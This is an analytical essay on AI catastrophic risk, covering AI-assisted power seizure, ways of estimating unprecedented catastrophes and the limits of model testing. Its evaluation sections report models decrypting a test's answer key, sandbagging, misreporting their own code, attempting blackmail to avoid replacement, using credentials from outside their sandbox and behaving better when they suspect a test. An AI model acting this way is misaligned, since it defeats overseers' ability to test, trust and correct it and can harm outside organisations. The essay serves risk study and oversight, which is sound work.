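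Seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn someone. Suppose a plot needs 200 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.98^200, or about 2%. If AI did the work of 180 of them, the chance that none of the other 20 exposed it would be 0.98^20, or about 67%. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments could gradually stop needing people's cooperation. A small group using AI to seize power would remove that need deliberately.

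The calculation assumes that the AI systems neither refuse nor report the plot, so it depends on whom they obey. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that successful alignment, meaning getting AI systems to do what their designers or users want, could itself be dangerous. They consider AI that surpasses people in virtually every kind of thinking. Such a system might take control from humanity if it pursued goals of its own. If it reliably did what its users wanted, a few of them could take control instead, for example by using it to manipulate the public. A would-be dictator could not carry out such a plan with a system that kept pursuing other goals.

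Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase misuse, but that developers could in principle find ones that don't. Their argument is philosophical and concerns systems that don't yet exist, so it can establish that a conflict between aligning AI and preventing misuse is possible, but can't measure it.

Current cases suggest that an unreliable AI system is less of an obstacle to ordinary crime than to a seizure of power. The spies who misused Claude in 2025 succeeded against some targets even though the model exaggerated and invented results, because they could check its output and try elsewhere when it failed. People planning a coup may get only one attempt, so they would have a much greater need for a system they could trust.

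Developers can train a model to obey its users in most things but refuse to help with serious harm. This protects against malicious customers, but less so against a company executive or government that controls the training and could remove the refusals. Restricting a powerful model to a few trusted organisations has a similar weakness, because it keeps the model away from terrorists but gives those organisations an advantage over everyone else.

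Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore emphasize good governance, alongside technical measures that limit what an AI system can do regardless of its goals. For example, a developer could require several people from independent bodies to approve any change to what its model refuses to do. No single executive or minister could then secretly change the model to serve their own purposes, and it would remain just as reliable for everyone else.

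## Estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened

Nobody has yet used AI to overthrow a government or start a pandemic, and no AI system has permanently escaped human control. Assessors therefore have no past cases from which to estimate how likely such events are.

### Why counting fails

By the rule of three, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If a government wanted to show from the record alone that some AI catastrophe has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, it would need

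n ≈ 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 years

without one. That is more than twice as long as people have farmed. Capable AI agents have existed for about two years. The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for so few trials, but the full equation, (1 − p)^2 = 0.05, gives p ≈ 0.78. Two quiet years therefore rule out only yearly probabilities above 78%.

Nuclear operators can pool their experience, so 400 reactors running for a year provide 400 reactor-years of evidence. A million copies of one AI model running for a year don't provide a million years of evidence, because they may all share the disposition that would cause the catastrophe. The record also goes out of date, since a developer that replaces its model every six months never has more than six months of experience with the current one. Older models are some guide to a similar successor, but a catastrophe is most likely to come from an ability the older models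 lacked.

Airliners became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed what they found. This approach would not work for the worst AI outcomes. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can fully observe loss of control only once they can no longer reliably contain the system or shut it down.

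Events too rare to appear in any record can also account for most of the expected harm. Suppose AI causes 100 accidents a year that cost £1 million each, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a £1 trillion catastrophe. The accidents cost £100 million a year, and the catastrophe adds an expected £1 billion. Yet there is a 95% chance that 50 years will pass without the catastrophe (0.999^50). The average recorded loss over those years would then be £100 million a year, one eleventh of the expected loss.

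Without cases to count, analysts can break a catastrophe into steps, build a model from smaller events of the same kind, or ask experts for their judgment.

### Event trees and the Rasmussen report

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem in the 1950s, according to *WASH-1400*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Bartel, 2016). For a 1957 study, officials asked experts how likely a major reactor accident was. Some refused to give a number because doing so would lend credence to the idea that anyone could calculate the probability.

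Engineers eventually made progress by dividing the accident into smaller failures that had happened before. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a leaking pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Each path through the tree is a possible accident. If a pipe leaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the emergency pumps fail in one leak out of 100, and the containment building then fails one time in ten, the yearly chance of a serious release is

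1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in a million

The figure for the pumps might come from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. For example, the pumps stop if the power fails or if both motors fail. Engineers multiply the probabilities of independent causes that must occur together. When any one cause is enough, they add the probabilities, provided these are small.

An estimate of the chance that several parts fail together can be far too low if it leaves out shared causes, such as one mechanic who has maintained two motors badly. In 1965 a contractor put the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident at a reactor between 1 in 10^8 and 1 in 10^16. At the lower figure, a reactor would have one such accident, on average, in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US regulator, did not believe this and later blamed the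 error on leaving out these common-cause failures.

Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, led a much more thorough attempt, which took more than 50 people about three years. The NRC published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, often called the Rasmussen report. Officials presented the results with more confidence than the data justified. One told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind in poker twice. In 1978 a review committee praised the method but concluded that the team had considerably underestimated its uncertainty and dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error. The NRC withdrew its support for the report's executive summary in January 1979.

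Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the accident restored the credibility of the report, which had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns. Until then, safety work had concentrated on large pipe breaks. Rasmussen's team had also predicted that the plant would contain most of the damage. But Bartel notes that the team had not foreseen the actual sequence of events, in which operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed. The team had also studied a different reactor design.

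The accident was good evidence that the tree included the right weak points. It was a poor test of the tree's probabilities, because when an event has happened only once, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times it.

An event tree for loss of control would be less reliable than one for a reactor. Rasmussen's team had records of failed pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable records for most of the steps by which an AI system might escape control. The failures would also be less like chance events than equipment failures are, because a misaligned agent might wait to act until a safeguard was out of service.

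### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. The report divides the path to this outcome into a chain of steps and gives each step a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

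| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
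| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These probabilities are one person's judgments, and modest changes to them make a large difference. If both 40% steps rise to 60%, the result more than doubles:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ 12%

Carlsmith called the original estimate "highly-unstable" and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. An appendix gives a range from about 1% to about 40%.

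Critics argue that long chains of steps produce estimates that are too low. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021) praised the report's reasoning but called its 5% estimate "much too low". One problem is that people hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Five steps at 90% each multiply to 59%, and five at 80% multiply to 33%, so an analyst can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

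It is also hard to estimate a step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to align. If it is hard, three later steps each have a 70% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step alone looks 40% likely, and multiplying the three gives 6.4%. But the steps tend to happen together, so the correct answer is the average of 0.7^3 and 0.1^3, or about 17%. Carlsmith's method accounts for this dependence, but someone estimating by intuition can easily overlook it.

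A chain of conditions covers only one route to disaster. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short forum entry, contrasts Carlsmith's argument, in which every condition must hold for a catastrophe to happen, with a later one by Soares, in which any of several conditions is enough. If there were ten independent routes to catastrophe with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one would be about 65% (1 − 0.9^10).

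Listing routes has the opposite bias, because every extra route raises the total. Carlsmith partly answered the charge of bias by restating the argument with three premises instead of six, which again gave about 5%. This suggests that the number of steps did not determine the result, although Carlsmith already knew the first answer when working out the second. Dividing the argument into steps at least lets critics see which judgment to dispute, whereas a bare estimate of 5% or 50% may rest on the same mistakes without revealing them.

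### Building a model of misuse

Modellers of AI-enabled cyberattacks have some history to start from, because criminals were breaking into computers before they had AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed attempt so far to model these attacks. For each of nine scenarios, the team used threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate yearly losses without AI. They divided every attack into stages taken from a public catalogue of hackers' methods, then estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each stage and the damage.

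They linked these changes to AI models' scores on two sets of hacking exercises. An expert looked at an exercise and estimated, for example, how often attackers would get into a company's network if they had an AI system able to solve it. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, which required 50 estimates from each of them. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for each estimate, then revised their answers after discussing their disagreements.

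The team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts to produce the thousands of estimates needed for all nine scenarios. A human specialist checked the estimates for implausible values.

The team combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. The program picks one expert, draws a value for each factor at random from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get a year's losses. Repeating this thousands of times gives a spread of possible losses. For the human experts, the average lay above the middle half of the results, which happens when a few extreme values pull the average up. For example, nine results of £1 million and one of £91 million have an average of £10 million.

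The simulated experts agreed closely with the human experts on probabilities. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and they predicted a much smaller increase in total risk. Results for the scenarios that relied on simulated experts may therefore be too low. The human experts made odd judgments too. One estimated a third as many attackers with AI as without it, apparently having ignored the starting value.

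In the model, the AI of October 2025 reduced the risk of espionage by the most capable state hackers, because small falls in several factors multiplied into a large one. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which removed extreme values and lowered the average. In the Chinese campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, Claude invented results that its operators had to check, which supports part of this reasoning. But Claude also did most of the work, so an overall reduction in risk is hard to believe.

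The team also estimated the risk if AI could reliably solve every exercise in both sets, and found it significantly higher than with the AI of October 2025. Models have improved quickly at hacking since then, so this second estimate is probably closer to present conditions.

### What experts and forecasters believe

Where even a baseline is missing, analysts can still ask people who have thought about the problem. The largest organised attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, a mixture of specialists and superforecasters, to make predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. A post on the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute gives these medians:

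| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The 88 superforecasters had strong records, but mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within two years. The medians for AI experts come from only about 30 people.

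Because the organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would forecast. Those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. This could reflect better judgment, but the superforecasters did well mainly by predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

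Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially about distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

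The choice of experts may also have affected the results. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, as had 9% of the superforecasters.

Another commenter cited a related survey of the public, in which people who gave the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it probably affected the tournament's participants less, although nobody had tested this.

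Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of them. Superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

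Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both expected too much progress in climate technology. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relation to their views on long-term risk, so the experts' correct short-term forecasts do not show that they were also right about the danger.

Different expectations about AI progress also don't explain most of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to do nearly all human work would arrive by 2070. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'.

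The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, which had 339 members when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described it. In May and June 2026, the panel considered two possible futures for the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 2% in the slow future and 10% in the rapid one. The overall figure is 6% if the two futures are treated as equally likely and everything between them is ignored.

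The same survey asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts gave this a 62% chance, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. In 2022 superforecasters doubted that AI would kill a large share of humanity, but in 2026 they rated serious harm slightly more likely than the experts did, so they are not simply less worried about AI.

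Surveys that use the word "catastrophe" may measure different things. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study, published in June 2026, in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged 18 of these risks more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years. The institute's panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1% at most, even with rapid progress. But $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic in the MIT study, while the institute's definition requires more than 800 million deaths.

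### Why misuse is easier to estimate than loss of control

All these methods work better for misuse than for loss of control. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that misuse and crime already show up clearly in real incidents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that a lack of relevant historical data makes loss of control harder to estimate.

An estimate is likely to be further off when it rests on a chain of judgments than when it rests on data. If analysts know yearly ransomware losses to within a factor of two, and AI's effect on those losses to within a factor of three, their answer should be within a factor of six. In a chain like Carlsmith's, all six steps are judgments, and if each were too low by a factor of two, the answer would be 64 times too low. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but one person's errors often have the same cause,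 such as general optimism about technology.

Past misuse is a good basis for a forecast only if conditions are still similar. Aum Shinrikyo's failures with biological weapons are evidence of how hard such weapons were to make in the 1990s. If AI removes the obstacle that stopped the cult, a forecast based on those failures will underestimate the risk. The number of groups that want to cause mass death may change more slowly, so the past is probably a better guide to how many people will try than to how many will succeed.

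A handful of near misses, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are the closest thing to a record of loss of control, and they are evidence mainly about the early steps toward a catastrophe.

Huang and colleagues combined tests of a model's motives, abilities and skill at evading monitors into a single score. Across 13 models, the score correlated strongly with how often the models failed in simulated emergencies. Such a score could help a regulator decide which model to examine first, but it doesn't measure the probability that people will lose control of one.

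### What rough estimates are good for

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) assesses the arguments without assigning probabilities, because estimates for unprecedented events are subjective and nobody can check them against experience. That is a reasonable objection to treating 5% as a measurement. But governments and companies still have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and those decisions implicitly assume a probability even if nobody writes it down.

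A rough estimate can show which disagreements matter most. In Carlsmith's chain, changing the last step from 80% to 100% raises the total only from 4.3% to 5.4%. Changing the third step, on how hard it is to build safe systems, from 10% to 80% raises it from 1.3% to 10.3%. The same change to the fifth step, on whether people could stop the systems before losing power for good, has the same effect. Research funding would therefore reduce the uncertainty more if it went to either of these questions rather than the last one.

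Dividing the estimate into steps can also show how new evidence should change it. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that the necessary systems would become possible and affordable by 2070, and many forecasters now expect them decades before then. Treating the first two steps as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other figures raises the estimate from about 5% to about 10%. The actual increase could be larger, because earlier arrival also leaves less time to learn how to build such systems safely.

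Further evidence could raise or lower the estimate. If developers trained agents not to cheat and the agents then behaved well in unfamiliar situations with more at stake, the third step would become less likely. If companies kept taking a week to discover what their agents had done, the fifth step would become more likely.

An estimate of how much a safeguard would reduce the risk can be more reliable than an estimate of the total risk. If a better way of detecting and shutting down stray agents halved the probability of the fifth step, it would halve the risk from the whole chain, whether that risk started at 1% or 40%.

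## What tests of advanced systems can and cannot show

Most of the evidence that could change these estimates comes from testing the models. Researchers call a test of what a model can do, or of what it tends to do, an evaluation, and developers usually run evaluations before release. Getting from a test result to a conclusion about risk takes four steps:

1. Choose a harmful outcome, such as a criminal using AI to shut down a hospital's computers.
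2. Pick tasks that can stand in for it, such as breaking into a practice network that resembles a hospital's.
3. Get the model's best performance on those tasks, with good tools, plenty of time and its refusals switched off.
4. Draw a conclusion about the world, for example that the model would give a criminal little help against a real hospital.

The third step changes when testers want to know how a model tends to behave, because they need to observe its ordinary behaviour rather than its best performance.

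Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 show how much judgment it takes to decide whether test results indicate danger. Teams used the model to plan difficult projects, some of them involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the next danger threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but complained that nobody knew what score would have changed it. If a developer doesn't set that score in advance, results may keep rising by small amounts without any increase seeming large enough to matter.

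The UN panel's July report lists six problems with assessing AI. Developers design most of the safety tests and hold most of the information. Models may have memorised the answers to tests, and many tests have become too easy. Models can also deceive people, and they may detect that they are being tested. Agents are harder to test than chatbots, especially when several of them interact.

### When a test becomes too easy

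A test can't rank two models that both get almost everything right. The UN panel reports that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% in 2026. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), researchers built a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, because leading models were already scoring above 90% on popular older ones. The top score on the new exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

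Very hard questions are also difficult to mark. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that the official answers to 16 were wrong or physically impossible. A perfect physicist would therefore score about 84% on those 99 questions. A model that scored 90% would have to match some of the wrong answers, perhaps because it had seen them before.

Some models find a test's answer key while taking it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking, then found the encrypted answers and decrypted them, so those runs did not measure how well it could find such information.

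An easy test is informative about risk only when a model fails it. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's errors, such as misreading subtle instructions, and partly on information from Anthropic. METR would have needed more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

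### When a failure means little

A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the testers did not draw it out. The choice of settings alone can lead testers to badly underestimate a model. In one test of simple questions, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash met a strict standard of consistency 8% of the time when it answered immediately and 45% of the time when it could reason at length first.

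Tests can also understate risk because testers make fewer attempts than attackers might. If a model succeeds at a break-in 5% of the time, testers who run it ten times will most likely see at most one success. A criminal who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50). After release, thousands of users will also try tools and instructions that the testers never thought of.

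The UN panel warns that a model could also hide dangerous abilities by deliberately scoring lower on tests of them, whether or not anyone instructed it to. Anyone who saw only the lower score could mistake it for the limit of the model's ability.

### What an average hides

Accident risk depends heavily on a system's consistency, which an average score doesn't measure. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were in 136 groups of four close variants, and a model counted as consistent on a group only if it answered each variant correctly four times, or 16 times in a row.

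The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on all 16 tries, their average fell to 86%.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

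If a model failed 3% of the time and every failure was independent, it would get through 16 attempts without an error only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The best models get through all 16 more often because their failures cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right. A tester who asked each question once could easily miss the second kind.

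Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the 86% doesn't measure reliability in everyday work. People got 90.8% of the original questions right in one attempt, but their mistakes differed from the models'. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, which people found relatively easy to read. A supervisor who expects an AI system to make the same mistakes as a person may therefore check the wrong things.

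Which column matters depends on the harm. A hospital that uses a model to read labels needs it to be right every time. A criminal who can discard failed attempts may need only one success in 16, and by that measure the best and worst models in the table are almost equal.

### The cost of testing agents

A model can answer a quiz question in seconds, but an agent may work on a realistic task for days. Suppose one run costs £50. By the rule of three, a developer would need 300 runs without a failure, costing £15,000, to show that an agent does something dangerous in fewer than 1% of runs. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 runs and cost £1.5 million, and the developer may replace the model a few months later. With only 38 tasks, a perfect record could not rule out a failure rate of nearly 8%.

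Someone must also judge what the agent did. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, on tasks designed to tempt agents into cheating. The model seemed almost completely honest, and the tester at first assumed that the few cheating verdicts were errors by the automatic grader. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers used in its own code, which a quick reading of its account would have missed.

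### Evaluation awareness

Better tasks and more runs would reduce all of these problems, but they would not ensure that a system behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which it must do for the tests to be representative. Drugs can't detect that they are being tested, and cars normally can't either. Volkswagen, however, sold diesel cars with software that its engineers had deliberately written to detect official emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness.

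Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it believes they are real and in 0.1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of evaluations, the testers will measure a rate of

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

If the system believes that all real work is real, the true rate is about five times the rate measured in the tests. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

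By 2025, models could often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of records from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test record as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that this ability had become more common, and warned that tests before release could therefore miss dangerous capabilities.

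Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 was placed in a fictional company and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers asked it to consider first whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers did not control which conclusion it reached, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

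An experiment by peralice avoids that weakness by changing a single line. In one task that tempts agents to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It covers only one artificial task, and a model that has just been told it is being tested may behave differently from one that has guessed it. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that a newer model can respond much more strongly than its predecessor to being told about a test.

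Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it is considering whether it is being tested. When Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it found such signs in about 29% of its main behavioural tests. For later models, it counted the signs only when they were connected to a definite choice the model made. By that stricter measure, the share was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) reports these figures in a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

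Anthropic accepts that models' awareness of being tested is a problem. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic said this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The same model used login details or files from outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Some of that improvement is probably real, because Opus 5.5 did almost as well (3.3%) with fewer internal signs of awareness, but the test results alone can't show how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

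### Whether tests exaggerate the danger

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In a version of the blackmail experiment that did not ask the model whether the scenario was real, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had arranged the story so that the model found evidence of an affair just before it was due to be replaced and had few other ways to prevent the replacement. They knew of no such case in real use. The model may have been continuing a plot like those in its training data, and the 96% rate says very little about how often an email assistant would attempt blackmail in an ordinary office.

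A model may also break rules in a test because it thinks nothing there is real, which would raise the measured rate of misbehaviour. Suspicion can also make a model refuse more often, which would make it look safer but less useful than it is. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, attributes much of that model's increase in voiced suspicion to more refusals and a change in how it phrased them. The clearest cases came mainly from extreme scenarios, such as one that told the model a misaligned AI had stolen it, or from scenarios that hinted at a test.

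The rate at which a model misbehaves in an artificial scenario is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. To estimate real harm, an assessor would also need to know how often the scenario occurs, which hardly anyone knows. If a model misbehaves half the time in a situation that arises once in ten million conversations, and people hold a billion conversations a day with it, it will misbehave about 50 times a day.

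The objection that tests are artificial is weaker when the question is whether a model can do something at all. If an agent breaks out of its test environment even once, that proves it can, however odd the test scenario. The attacks of July 2026 also began inside tests but reached real organisations. Artificial tests can therefore err in either direction, so always raising or always lowering their results would not correct them.

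### More realistic tests

Testers can make tests harder for a model to detect by copying real work, with ordinary file names, half-finished documents and users who make typing mistakes. Such tests cost more to build than a quiz, and the UN panel notes that few organisations have invested enough to create them. Each improvement may also work only until the next model learns to detect the remaining artificial details.

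Tests are most realistic in the real world, but there they can hurt people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's July test, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives agents internet access by default in these tests. This makes the tests safer, but the lack of access gives an agent another clue that it is being tested.

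### Looking inside the model

If researchers can find the internal activity that represents "this is a test", they can suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. When Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, the model behaved slightly worse. In the same test on the later Claude Opus 4.7, deception rose more than it had in earlier models. Suppressing this activity comes closer than most methods to showing what a model would do if it believed a situation was real.

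However, suppressing one pattern of activity may leave others that serve the same purpose, or disturb something unrelated. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 also depended on an AI judge's reading of the internal evidence. Reading a model's written reasoning is easier but misses some cases, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness of tests into words. Outsiders can rarely check any of this because developers seldom give them the necessary access to the model's parameters or internal activity.

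### Letting outsiders test

Outside testers have less reason than a developer to want a reassuring result, but they usually depend on the developer for access. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten working days to run a few of its own tests. Anthropic could review and edit the published summaries of this assessment and of METR's work on Mythos 5.2, though METR approved the final texts and was not paid.

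Outside reviewers sometimes assess a company's report without testing the model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review like this can find a gap in the company's argument, but not a dangerous result that the company left out or never looked for.

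The reviewers expect the terms of access to change, since Anthropic has announced deeper access for independent evaluators. The UN panel says AI lacks the standardised independent testing that medicines and aircraft have. Even full access would not remove evaluation awareness, because a model could still recognise an outsider's test.

### Watching after release

AI developers can check their tests by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, much as researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. If a developer predicted from tests that an agent would exceed its permissions in 0.2% of tasks, and monitoring found 1%, the developer would know that the tests had led it to underestimate the rate by a factor of about five.

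Events outside planned evaluations have already led Anthropic to change a risk assessment. In its September report on Mythos 5.1, the company raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the summer's incidents. Those incidents happened during tests, but people were alarmed by their effect on outside organisations.

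Monitoring also has gaps. It doesn't cover downloaded open-weight models, and the UN panel found no common standard for studying use while protecting users' privacy. Monitors may also miss the same subtle misbehaviour that testers miss. Comparing test results with behaviour in use requires enough cases of misbehaviour to estimate a rate. Such a comparison can correct an estimate of how often agents delete the wrong files, but the first case of a permanent loss of control would come too late to be useful.

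## How developers and governments decide without a reliable estimate

Courts and regulators deal with most harm from current systems after it has happened. A victim can sue, a manufacturer can recall a faulty product, as Waymo did, and investigators can learn from incident reports. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger just over C$800 because its website's chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It didn't need to estimate how often airline chatbots make such mistakes, because the passenger had a screenshot and knew how much he had overpaid.

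Liability also prevents some harm, since a company that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to avoid them. But this incentive weakens when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, so someone has to act before harm on that scale occurs. Suppose a developer worth £100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a £1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is £1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most £100 billion, so its own expected loss is only £100 million a year. Liability therefore gives it reason to spend only a tenth of what the danger justifies on prevention.

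### Capability thresholds

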